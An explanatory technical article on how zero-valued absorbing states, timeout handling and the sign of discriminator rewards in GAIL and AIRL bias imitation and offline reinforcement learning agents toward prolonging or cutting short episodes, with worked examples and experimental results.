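# Implicit survival and absorbing-state biases in imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning

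## How the end of an episode gets a value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of this training runs in episodes, such as one attempt at a maze, one game, or one walk by a simulated robot until it falls over. Sometimes the form of the reward leads an agent to prolong its episodes, although neither the people who set the task nor the people who demonstrated it wanted that. This is a survival bias, and the opposite preference, for short episodes, is a termination bias. Both arise because standard software assigns a value of zero to everything after an episode ends, which may be more or less than the agent would have collected by continuing.

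In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. It tends to stay in situations that the recordings cover, so its behavior can look competent and careful even when the recorded rewards are wrong.

### States, rewards and returns

Time runs in steps. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives the next state together with a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it acts: for each state, a probability for each available action. The agent's objective, in the formulation of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

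G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the hundredth reward in the series counts about 37% as much as the first. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the series never stops.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Most algorithms learn estimates of these values. Many do so by bootstrapping, which means they add the reward just received to γ times the current estimate for the next state, then move the old estimate towards that total. Each state's estimate therefore depends on the estimate for the next state until the episode stops, where the algorithm needs a value to use in place of a further estimate.

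### Terminal states and the zero after them

A terminal state is one in which the task itself ends, such as a fall or a reached goal. The return of an episode that ends after T steps has only T terms, whereas the return of an endless task has infinitely many. To cover both cases with one set of formulas, the textbook approach adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends. This state leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of zero. An episode with rewards +1, +1, +1 becomes the endless series +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, …, which has the same sum. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), among others, uses the two terms for the same thing, but it helps to distinguish the terminal state, where the robot falls, from the absorbing state added afterwards for the mathematics.

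In code the absorbing state usually disappears into a single factor. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a tutorial page on a widely used algorithm, gives the number towards which the estimate moves as

r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, and d is 1 if s′ is terminal and 0 if not. When the episode ends, the factor (1 − d) wipes out the whole second term and only r remains. There is a practical reason for this besides the definition. No recorded step ever starts from a terminal state, so the learning algorithm never corrects the estimate there, and without the factor an arbitrary number would leak backwards into every state that leads to the end.

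The factor is zero whether the episode ends with a goal or a broken leg, so any difference in value between the two endings has to come from the rewards.

### Who chose the rewards

Giving the end of an episode a value of zero is usually fine when a person writes the rewards by hand, because that person knows about the zero and chooses rewards that suit it. The textbook's maze gives −1 for every step before the exit, so zero is the highest value available and the agent learns to leave quickly. Its pole-balancing task, in which a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, gives +1 for every step without a failure. Zero is then the lowest value available, so the agent learns to keep the pole up. Neither reward would work in the other task. In an exercise from the same chapter, a maze designer gives +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting, and finds that the robot does not improve.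 The total reward is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it has no reason to hurry.

The rule for when an episode ends can implicitly specify much of the task. According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, a method that learns a reward in CartPole (the pole task) or MountainCar, where a car has to reach a hilltop, needs to get only the reward's sign right.

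Giving the end of an episode a value of zero causes problems when the other rewards were not chosen relative to that zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observe that many imitation algorithms learn a reward for every ordinary step and leave the absorbing state at zero, often implicitly. The learned rewards may all be positive or all negative because of the reward formula, not the expert's behaviour. Rewards fitted to people's preferences between examples of behaviour have a related problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that adding a constant to the fitted reward function leaves the likelihood of the preference data unchanged. The data therefore cannot identify the constant, which can determine whether ending is desirable in tasks whose episodes vary in length.

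The problem also occurs with hand-written rewards. Engineers who train robots often stop an episode early, for safety or to save time, and the software assigns the stop a value of zero. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), this can overvalue a failure badly enough for the agent to learn the wrong policy. If every ordinary step carries a penalty, say for energy use or distance from a target, the agent can avoid further penalties by falling over.

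### A constant reward, worked through

The simplest case shows the effect most clearly. Let every step pay the same reward c, whatever the agent does, and let the episode last T steps. The return is

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c

Multiply both sides by γ and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the first term and the last, which leaves (1 − γ)G = c(1 − γ^T), and so

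G = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward of c = +1 per step, an episode of ten steps has a return of about 9.6 and an episode of a thousand steps about 100. With c = −1, the returns are about −9.6 and −100, so the shorter episode has the higher return. The reward is the same for every state and action, so it contains no information about the task, but its sign alone determines whether shorter or longer episodes are preferred.

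A constant per-step reward slightly more than one hundredth the size of the goal reward can be enough to stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent can end the episode at any moment for a reward of 10, and each step of delay gives a reward of c. Waiting T steps and then ending the episode is worth 100c + γ^T(10 − 100c). If c is below 0.1, the term in parentheses is positive, so waiting lowers the total and the agent should end the episode at once. If c is above 0.1, the term is negative, so every further step of waiting raises the total and the best policy never ends the episode.

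In an endless task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so it does not change which policy is best. The same is true when experimenters give all episodes the same fixed length T. In an ordinary episodic task, the shift is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and T depends partly on what the agent does, so the constant can change which policy is best. This happens because the reward in the absorbing state stays at zero while all the other rewards change. Adding c to the absorbing state's reward as well would leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

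### When the clock stops the episode

Many episodes end because they reach a time limit that the experimenter set and that has nothing to do with the task. This is called truncation. An agent cut off this way, unlike one in a terminal state, could have gone on collecting rewards, so the time limit doesn't change the value of the state it had reached, which is generally not zero.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) say that treating a timeout as a real ending is a common mistake. They move the estimate towards the reward r alone only when the environment itself ends the episode. At every other step, including the last one before a timeout, they move it towards r plus the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state.

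The paper's grid example shows the effect of this mistake. One corner of the grid gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still carries none, and every episode stops after three steps. Since the agent can't observe the time, a move from any given square is the last one about one time in three, and the software then records that nothing follows. A square next to the larger reward is worth 49. By the paper's formula, the next square out is worth about 31 and the one beyond it about 20, so the value falls by roughly a third with each step of distance. The agent learns to go to the closer corner. With the correction, the same squares are worth 49, about 47.5 and about 46, and the agent goes to the corner with the reward of 50.

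Treating a time limit as a true ending makes the state at the limit look worse than it is when per-step rewards are positive, and better than it is when they are negative. In the negative case, reaching the time limit wrongly appears to be a way to avoid further penalties.

The damage extends beyond toy grids. Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, in short episodes (200 steps according to their introduction, 300 in the detailed account). With the correction, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), handling timeouts correctly raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20% on both flat and rough terrain, though the robots could learn without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains, especially for two simulated walkers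 that often reach the time limit, and says that researchers often overlook how timeouts are handled or leave it undocumented.

When the deadline is part of the task, a different fix is needed. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should see how much time remains. Given that information and a fixed period in which to cover ground, their Hopper learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which gains distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a racing car. If the race truly ends after the last lap, the car loses nothing by crashing just past the finishing line. If the finish is only a truncation, the car should drive as though more laps were coming, which is slightly slower but safer.

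Older software made it easy to mistake a timeout for a genuine ending. OpenAI's Gym, for years the standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, raised a single "done" flag in both cases, as Dsouza (2022) describes in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*. Gym recorded whether the time limit was responsible in a separate field that programmers had to know about. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports termination and truncation as separate signals. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, does the same and also keeps the final observation of a finished episode so that an algorithm can still estimate its value after a timeout. Separate signals keep programmers from confusing the two cases, but they don't change the value of zero assigned after a genuine ending.

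### Learning from demonstrations and from recordings

In imitation learning, the agent gets no reward from the task and instead learns to imitate demonstrations, usually from a person or an already trained program. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the recorded actions from the recorded states. It uses no reward and considers only the current step, so the zero at the end of an episode cannot bias it. However, it is prone to drift, because a small error takes the agent to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no demonstrations to follow. Adversarial imitation learning does plan ahead, using a reward based on a classifier's estimate of whether the expert or the learner produced a piece of behaviour, so the zero affects it considerably.

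In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of steps, without trying any actions itself. Each step records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent aims to maximise return, and it can in principle do better than whoever produced the data. Because it cannot check what would happen after an unrecorded action, modern methods are pessimistic and give such actions a low value.

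### Two meanings of survival

"Survival" means different things in imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, it means staying in the episode and continuing to collect rewards, as when a robot has not fallen or a game is not over. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses "survival instinct" for an incentive to remain, in the long run, among the states and actions that the dataset covers. This incentive comes from pessimism and does not involve a wish to stay switched on.

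An agent can stay close to the data without surviving in the imitation sense, and vice versa. Suppose every recorded run leaves a maze by the exit after ten steps. An agent that does the same never strays from the data, but its episode ends after those ten steps. If it instead circles forever in a corner that no recording visits, it survives in the imitation sense but is far from the data.

They can also have opposite effects within a single experiment. Li and colleagues trained an offline agent on the Hopper task with its reward negated. The ordinary reward is for moving forward without falling, so the negated version penalizes each good step. The agent stayed upright longer than the policies they compared it with, although the reasoning about constant rewards implies that it should have fallen as soon as it could.

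## How a discriminator's reward makes an imitator prolong or cut short its episodes

Adversarial imitation learning computes its reward from a classifier's output instead of using one written for the task. Two of the three common formulas for this reward fix its sign before training starts, so they can favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did.

### One round of training

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method known as GAIL, on which much later work builds. It needs recordings of an expert and an environment, usually a simulator, in which the learner can practise. Training repeats four steps:

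1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment and records every state-action pair along the way.
2. A neural network, the discriminator, receives pairs from the expert's recordings and pairs from the learner's runs. A small update to its weights makes it slightly better at telling them apart. Its output, D(s,a), is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. A formula turns D into a reward for each pair in the learner's runs.
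4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher return. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one round.

The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns to produce pictures that a classifier cannot distinguish from real ones. If training succeeds, the learner visits the same pairs as the expert in the same proportions, so the discriminator does no better than chance and D is 1/2 everywhere.

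The zero at the end of an episode enters the calculation in the algorithm's last step, which scores an action by adding up the rewards of all pairs from that action to the end of the episode.

Papers define D in two opposite ways. Ho and Ermon define it as the probability that a pair came from the learner, and their algorithm minimises the cost log D. If D is instead the probability that the pair came from the expert, minimising that cost is the same as maximising the reward −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues use the first definition in their training objective and the second in their rewards, so code that copied both literally would reward the learner for looking unlike the expert.

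### Three rewards from one classifier

Three formulas for the reward are in common use. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

All three rewards increase with D, so behaviour that resembles the expert's gets a higher reward. They differ in the value of D at which the reward is zero, and this matters only because the end of the episode also has a value of zero.

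GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Ho and Ermon build this into their derivation by assigning an infinite penalty to any candidate cost function that isn't negative everywhere, so the reward must be positive everywhere. The alternative reward, log D, is never positive.

The difference log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses it in AIRL, a method for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. AIRL is designed to learn a reward that stays useful after the environment changes, for instance when someone moves a wall in a maze, whereas GAIL is designed only to copy the policy.

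In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) write all three rewards as functions of ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy of a state-action pair to the learner's. A policy's occupancy of a pair measures how often it visits the pair, with later visits discounted. With an ideal discriminator, log D − log(1 − D) equals ℓ, GAIL's original reward equals log(1 + e^ℓ), and log D equals −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

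GAIL's original reward draws the learner towards state-action pairs that it visits less often than the expert does, and is close to zero for pairs that it visits far more often. The reward log D heavily penalizes pairs that the learner visits too often, but is close to zero for those it neglects. AIRL's reward encourages visits to neglected pairs and penalizes overused ones with equal strength.

Under GAIL's original reward, which is never negative, an action that the expert never takes earns about zero. A detour therefore delays the learner but brings no penalty. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) traces survival bias to rewards of this kind and termination bias to rewards that are always negative. The documentation of the `imitation` library warns that either bias can look like skill when it suits the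 task.

### A detour that pays

Kostrikov and colleagues show the survival bias in a task with three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal. From s₁ the agent can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can step to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s₁. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. The alternative path returns to s₁ once before reaching the goal, so it runs s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂, goal.

Write r₁ for the reward of moving from s₁ to s₂, r_back for stepping back, and r_goal for stepping to the goal. The two returns are

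expert's path: r₁ + γr_goal

one loop: r₁ + γr_back + γ²r₁ + γ³r_goal

The expert never steps back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that action a D near 0, and under GAIL's original reward r_back is close to zero. Leave it out, and the expert's path has the higher return only if γ²r₁ + γ³r_goal is less than γr_goal, which rearranges to

r₁ < r_goal(1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the factor on the right is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02, so the reward for the step to the goal would have to be roughly fifty times the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂.

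Kostrikov and colleagues set D to 1/2 for the step from s₁ and 2/3 for the step to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives these outputs if the learner currently walks the one-loop path. Half of the learner's pairs are then steps from s₁, a quarter are steps back and a quarter are steps to the goal. Half of the expert's pairs are steps from s₁ and half are steps to the goal. For the goal step, D is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

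The rewards come to −log(1/2) = 0.69 and −log(1/3) = 1.10. Their ratio is 0.63, about thirty times too high for the expert's path to win. That path returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The ratio is the same, so their conclusion stands.)

With these two rewards, the expert's path would have the higher return only if the discount factor γ were below about 0.73, far lower than the values normally used. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude more generally that whether GAIL can converge to the expert depends on γ and the layout of the task.

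### Whether the discriminator can correct it

One objection to this example is that the discriminator keeps training, so if the learner starts to loop, D should change until looping is no longer advantageous. The calculations below, which do not come from Kostrikov and colleagues, test that objection.

Suppose the learner already copies the expert perfectly. D is then 1/2 on both of the expert's pairs and near 0 on the step back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path gives a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.69, or about 1.38. Looping once before finishing gives about 2.05. Looping forever gives a reward of 0.69 on every second step, for a discounted return of about 35. Perfect imitation is therefore unstable, because the learner can increase its return by looping.

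GAIL changes the policy in small steps, but even a very small update makes a good imitator at s₂ more likely to step back to s₁. Stepping from s₂ to the goal earns 0.69. Stepping back earns nothing at once, but from s₁ the agent can collect the expert's 1.38 one step later, which is worth 1.37 after discounting.

Suppose the discriminator now adapts to the learner, which visits s₂ an average of n times for every time it finishes. Exactly half of the learner's pairs are steps from s₁, however often it loops, and the expert's share is the same. D therefore stays at 1/2 for those steps and r₁ stays at 0.69, so continued training never removes the reward for looping. The reward for the step to the goal does change. That step makes up 1/(2n) of the learner's pairs, so D becomes n/(n + 1) and the reward becomes log(n + 1). At n = 2, these equal the 2/3 and 1.10 of the original example.

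The adaptation goes in the right direction, since the reward for exiting rises as the learner loops more. But finishing at once beats one more loop only when r_goal exceeds r₁ × γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 34.5. Because r_goal grows only with the logarithm of n, the learner would have to pass through s₂ about 10¹⁵ times per finish before leaving became attractive, and no experiment runs that long. Programmers also cap the reward to keep training stable, as Jena and colleagues note, and with a cap below 34.5, r_goal can never reach the threshold.

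The problem also arises with more than three states. Jena and colleagues assume an expert path of any length and an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for every action the expert would take and zero for every other action. The learner follows the path until one step before the end, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one. It gives up the final reward of R but receives γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R for any γ above 0.618 and about 50R at γ = 0.99.

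The argument applies only to tasks in which the learner can leave the expert's path and return to it, as it could in most mazes but not on a one-way road. Even in those tasks, the learner will not always act on the incentive to loop, because the policy may fail to discover the loop or a time limit may keep the gains from it small. Ho and Ermon report, for instance, that GAIL outperformed all three of their comparison methods on mountain car, where the episode ends once the car reaches the hilltop.

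### Leaving early to stop the penalties

With log D as the reward, imitation works in the three-state task. Every step brings a penalty, the step back brings a large one, and the episode ends only at the goal, so the quickest way for the imitator to stop the penalties is to do what the expert did.

The situation is different when an episode can also end in failure. Jena and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to pick up a glass but breaks it, which makes the task impossible and ends the episode. Under a log D reward, breaking the glass stops the penalties just as picking it up does, and may be quicker.

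The incentive to end an episode early grows with the number of steps left. Suppose again that the learner copies the expert, so that each remaining step carries a penalty of 0.69, and that it could instead break the glass at once. With ten steps to go and γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty for finishing properly is about 6.6. The learner does better to finish as long as D for breaking the glass is below about 0.0013, which a classifier can plausibly reach. With a hundred steps to go, the penalty for finishing is about 44, and D would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹. If the discriminator's output never falls below one in a million, the penalty for breaking the glass is at most 13.8, so the learner does much better to break it.

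Once the learner has matched the expert, termination bias depends on the classifier's limits. An ideal discriminator would prevent it, because D would be exactly 0 for an action that the expert never takes, making the reward log D infinitely negative. Survival bias can remain even with an ideal discriminator, because the lowest reward that −log(1 − D) can give a wrong action is zero.

Termination bias is simple to explain early in training. An untrained learner rarely acts like the expert, so D is low for nearly everything it does. Every option brings a penalty, and the learner collects the fewest penalties in the shortest episode.

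### Why AIRL's reward starts out negative

Jena and colleagues argue that a reward that can take either sign avoids the biases toward prolonging episodes and cutting them short. They change their ideal discriminator to give R for an expert action and −R for any other. One step before the end, finishing earns R. Alternating between wrong and right actions instead earns −R + γR − γ²R and so on, which sums to −R/(1 + γ). This is negative for every discount factor, so looping is always worse than finishing. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse, because the agent receives −R instead of a final +R.

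The argument assumes that the discriminator rewards the right action whenever the learner takes it. In practice, the discriminator estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. This is easy early in training, when the learner acts far more erratically than the expert, so D is close to 0 on almost all of the learner's pairs. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, AIRL's rewards then tend to be negative, and learners often end their episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

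This bias persists after the first few rounds. Averaged over the learner's own pairs, an ideal discriminator's ℓ equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's distribution of pairs and the expert's. This divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The average AIRL reward is therefore negative until the imitation is perfect, and most negative when the learner is worst. Some pairs may still earn a positive reward, so a learner that has found enough of them can gain by continuing the episode.

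AIRL's bias disappears if training reaches the point where the learner matches the expert. Fu and colleagues show that D is then 1/2 everywhere, so AIRL's reward is zero on every step, the same as the value of the absorbing state. Leaving the expert's path would bring a heavy penalty. Perfect imitation is therefore stable under AIRL, but not under GAIL's original reward. It is hard to reach, because a learner that ends every episode in its first few steps never tries the later parts of the task, where the discriminator would now reward it highly for acting like the expert.

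In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) use AIRL to train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. They report that the discriminator typically classifies correctly, which makes the average reward negative and often leads agents to end their episodes as fast as possible. A stronger discriminator makes this worse because it separates real from simulated driving more sharply, which lowers the rewards and gives the policy less reason to avoid a collision.

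Earlier work on the same problem added a constant of 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues replace it with an offset that they recompute in each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. They say the fixed constant encourages survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the discriminator. This is true if optimal behaviour means matching the recorded traffic, but not if it means the policy with the highest return, which the constant must change to stop the crashes.

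### What the matching guarantee leaves out

Ho and Ermon prove that their framework leads to a policy that matches the expert, but their proof is for a process that never ends, so it does not contradict the three-state example.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" (GAIL) uses the occupancy measure, which Ho and Ermon define for each state–action pair as the sum, over all time steps t, of γ^t times the probability of being at that pair at time t. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's measure has copied the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon show that inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted cost function, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting cost, matches the expert's measure exactly. GAIL is a practical relaxation of this method. Apart from an optional bonus for randomness, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence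 between the learner's and the expert's measures, which is zero only when the two are equal.

In an endless process, every valid occupancy measure satisfies a balance condition. The weight of a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the weight that flows in from other states. Sum this over all states and the total weight M satisfies

M = 1 + γM, so M = 1/(1 − γ)

In an endless task with γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100 for every policy. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change how policies rank, so Ho and Ermon can require a cost that is negative everywhere without losing generality.

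Recordings of an episodic task stop at the terminal state, so the total discounted occupancy depends on how long the episode lasts. In the three-state task, it is 1.99 for the expert, 3.94 for the path with one loop, and 100 for a learner that never leaves. A full account of the expert would add 98.01 for time in the absorbing state, so the training data omit 98% of the expert's occupancy.

The discriminator cannot make up for the omission, because it compares proportions. Steps from s₁ make up half of the expert's pairs and half of the endless looper's, so the discriminator cannot detect that the looper takes far more of them. But the policy update adds up rewards over the whole episode, so the number of steps affects it.

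Counting the time after the episode ends reverses the result. Suppose the discriminator were also trained on the absorbing state. D would be 1/2 there, because a perfect imitator spends as much time in that state as the expert does, so each step after the end would also earn 0.69. The expert's path would then return 69.3, looping once 68.6 and looping forever 34.8, so perfect imitation would be stable. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore propose learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of leaving it at zero.

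AIRL's theory has a similar gap. Fu and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their method recovers the true reward up to an additive constant in deterministic environments where that reward depends only on the state. They note in a supporting proof that this constant does not affect the optimal policy. But as with rewards fitted to people's preferences, adding a constant can change the optimal policy when the agent's actions determine how long an episode lasts.

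*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies the same omission outside imitation learning, in contrastive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to reach goals by distinguishing the future states that follow an action from those that don't. When failures end episodes, the standard method ignores the weight of the futures that were cut off, so it systematically overestimates the agent's prospects. The paper's correction restores that weight in both the value estimates and the policy update, using only a one-bit signal of whether the episode ended in failure.

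## What experiments show about episode-length bias in imitators

### A Hopper with nothing to imitate

An imitator may score well on a benchmark because it learned from the demonstrations, or because the sign of its reward favours the right episode length. Kostrikov and colleagues separated these explanations with a control on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They used an untrained GAIL discriminator with its output fixed at 0.5 for every state-action pair. GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.69 on every step whatever the robot does, so the learner gets no information from demonstrations. It still reached episode rewards of around 1000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behaviour cloning.

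The control replaces the discriminator's learned reward with a constant positive reward. Because a fall ends the episode, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can still use this reward to teach the Hopper not to fall. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that a good score is difficult to credit to GAIL's learned reward, because the learner can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward.

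Two details make this result a little less striking. The standard Hopper task gives 1 point per step for staying upright, plus points for forward speed, and stops after 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still to the end would score about 1,000, so the agent may never have learned to hop. The comparison also put behaviour cloning at a disadvantage. In their experiments on standard robot tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, a common practice that makes imitation harder. They note that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full demonstrations.

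### A pair of tasks with opposite answers

A survival bias can only look like skill on the Hopper, but *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small diagnostic tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, that expose the bias by having opposite right answers. Both use the three-state layout of Kostrikov and colleagues' example, with a limit of ten steps per episode.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− differ only in the reward for each step, which is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The expert therefore goes back and forth until time runs out in EarlyTerm+ and leaves as soon as it can in EarlyTerm−. An algorithm that follows the demonstrations should pass both tasks, but one whose behavior is determined by the sign of its own reward should pass only one.

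Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps, with 15 random seeds. The imitators also received 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, `imitation` library | expert level | worse than random |
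| GAIL, Stable Baselines library | expert level | worse than random |
| GAIL, code by Justin Fu | worse than random | expert level |
| Reward learning from preferences | random to expert, depending on the seed | random to expert, depending on the seed |

The task rules determine how far below random an imitator can score. A random policy lasts 3.9 steps on average, the quickest exit takes 2, and staying to the end takes 10. An imitator that never leaves would score about −3.3 on EarlyTerm−, although Freire and colleagues clipped negative scores at −1. An imitator that always leaves as early as possible would score about −0.3 on EarlyTerm+.

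Each of the three versions of GAIL failed one task, but they did not all fail the same one. Freire and colleagues infer that Fu's code produces negatively biased rewards and that the other two produce positively biased ones. They did not tune the algorithms' settings. This would seriously weaken an ordinary comparison, but it matters less here because poor tuning alone would not explain why a version performed at expert level on one task and worse than random on its mirror image.

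The preference learner failed for a different reason. It fits a reward to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and the version that Freire and colleagues tested compares stretches of equal length without accounting for early endings. Every step in these tasks gives the same reward, so all stretches tie and the comparisons contain no information to learn from. The learned reward stays at its random initial values, and whether it favours the right behaviour depends on the seed.

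### Robots that must not fall

Three-state tasks can show that a bias exists, but not how much it affects standard benchmarks. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas, three common ones and five of their own, on six simulated robots. Their main results come from GAIL with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with five demonstrations and five random seeds. The table gives their scores for four of the formulas, again with 0 for a low baseline and 1 for the expert, and adds whether an episode can end before the time limit.

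| Task | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The always-negative reward, log D, comes close to the expert or beats it on the two tasks that cannot end early, but scores about zero on the other four. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), does little better on those four, as one would expect if it starts out mostly negative. GAIL's original reward works on all six tasks. On the Hopper, its score relative to the expert is about three times the score obtained with the untrained discriminator, so the demonstrations seem to contribute a good deal there.

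Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought, and that the opposite bias is much more common. The second claim fits their data, at least for these benchmarks, but the first doesn't follow. In the four tasks that can end early, an early ending nearly always means a fall, so a survival bias pushes the robot the same way as the demonstrations do and could hardly have lowered the score. When Kostrikov and colleagues tried the same reward on a robot arm that had to finish quickly, it failed completely.

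Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the cause more directly in a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while randomly varying over 50 design choices, including the reward formula and the reinforcement learning algorithm. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of the scores of the agents that used it, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from trying 13 random settings of everything else.

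In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. These tasks are Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid, and one in which a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. On these five, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst.

One of the design choices was whether to use Kostrikov and colleagues' learned reward for the absorbing state. The reward function −log(1 − D) was far ahead on the five tasks without this addition, but its lead disappeared with it. The addition changes only how the algorithm treats the end of an episode, so it is hard to argue that −log(1 − D) had been ahead because it was better at imitation. Orsini and colleagues also take the result to suggest that the reward bias had driven much of the learning.

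With the absorbing state included, AIRL's reward performed best on every task with demonstrations from a trained program, and log D was only marginally worse. GAIL's original reward did worse on Humanoid and the pen task. Wang and Li, by contrast, reported scores of zero for AIRL's reward on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. However, the two studies differ in more than the absorbing state. Wang and Li ran a few fixed configurations, while Orsini and colleagues report how well each formula can perform when the other settings are good.

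### Results that the sign does not explain

The reward e^D failed on Ant, even with 20 demonstrations, and reached only a quarter of the expert's score on Walker2d. It always gives at least 1 per step, which should suit a robot that must not fall, so the sign of the reward does not alone determine performance. Wang and Li suspect that rewarding behaviour plainly unlike the expert's with at least 1 per step damages early training.

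That seems plausible, because with e^D the best possible step earns only about 2.7 times as much reward as the worst. The rewards D, D² and √D are also never negative, but they are almost zero for a step that the discriminator confidently classifies as non-expert, and they did about as well as −log(1 − D) on all six robots. Positive rewards encourage the robot to stay upright, but it needs differences in reward between steps to learn to walk.

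The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also reverse a result. Wang and Li tested four imitators, combining each of two ways of training the discriminator with PPO and with TD3. They report the four-way comparison only for BipedalWalker, which they consider representative. In that environment, AIRL's reward did very well with TD3 and poorly with PPO. The reward −1/D, which is never above −1, had some success with PPO and failed with TD3. Only log D behaved as its sign would suggest, failing with all four imitators.

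Some failures have nothing to do with episode length. On Reacher, where all episodes have the same length, Wang and Li found that with a single demonstration, AIRL's reward succeeded in fewer than 60% of runs and log D in about half. With five demonstrations, few runs failed with either reward.

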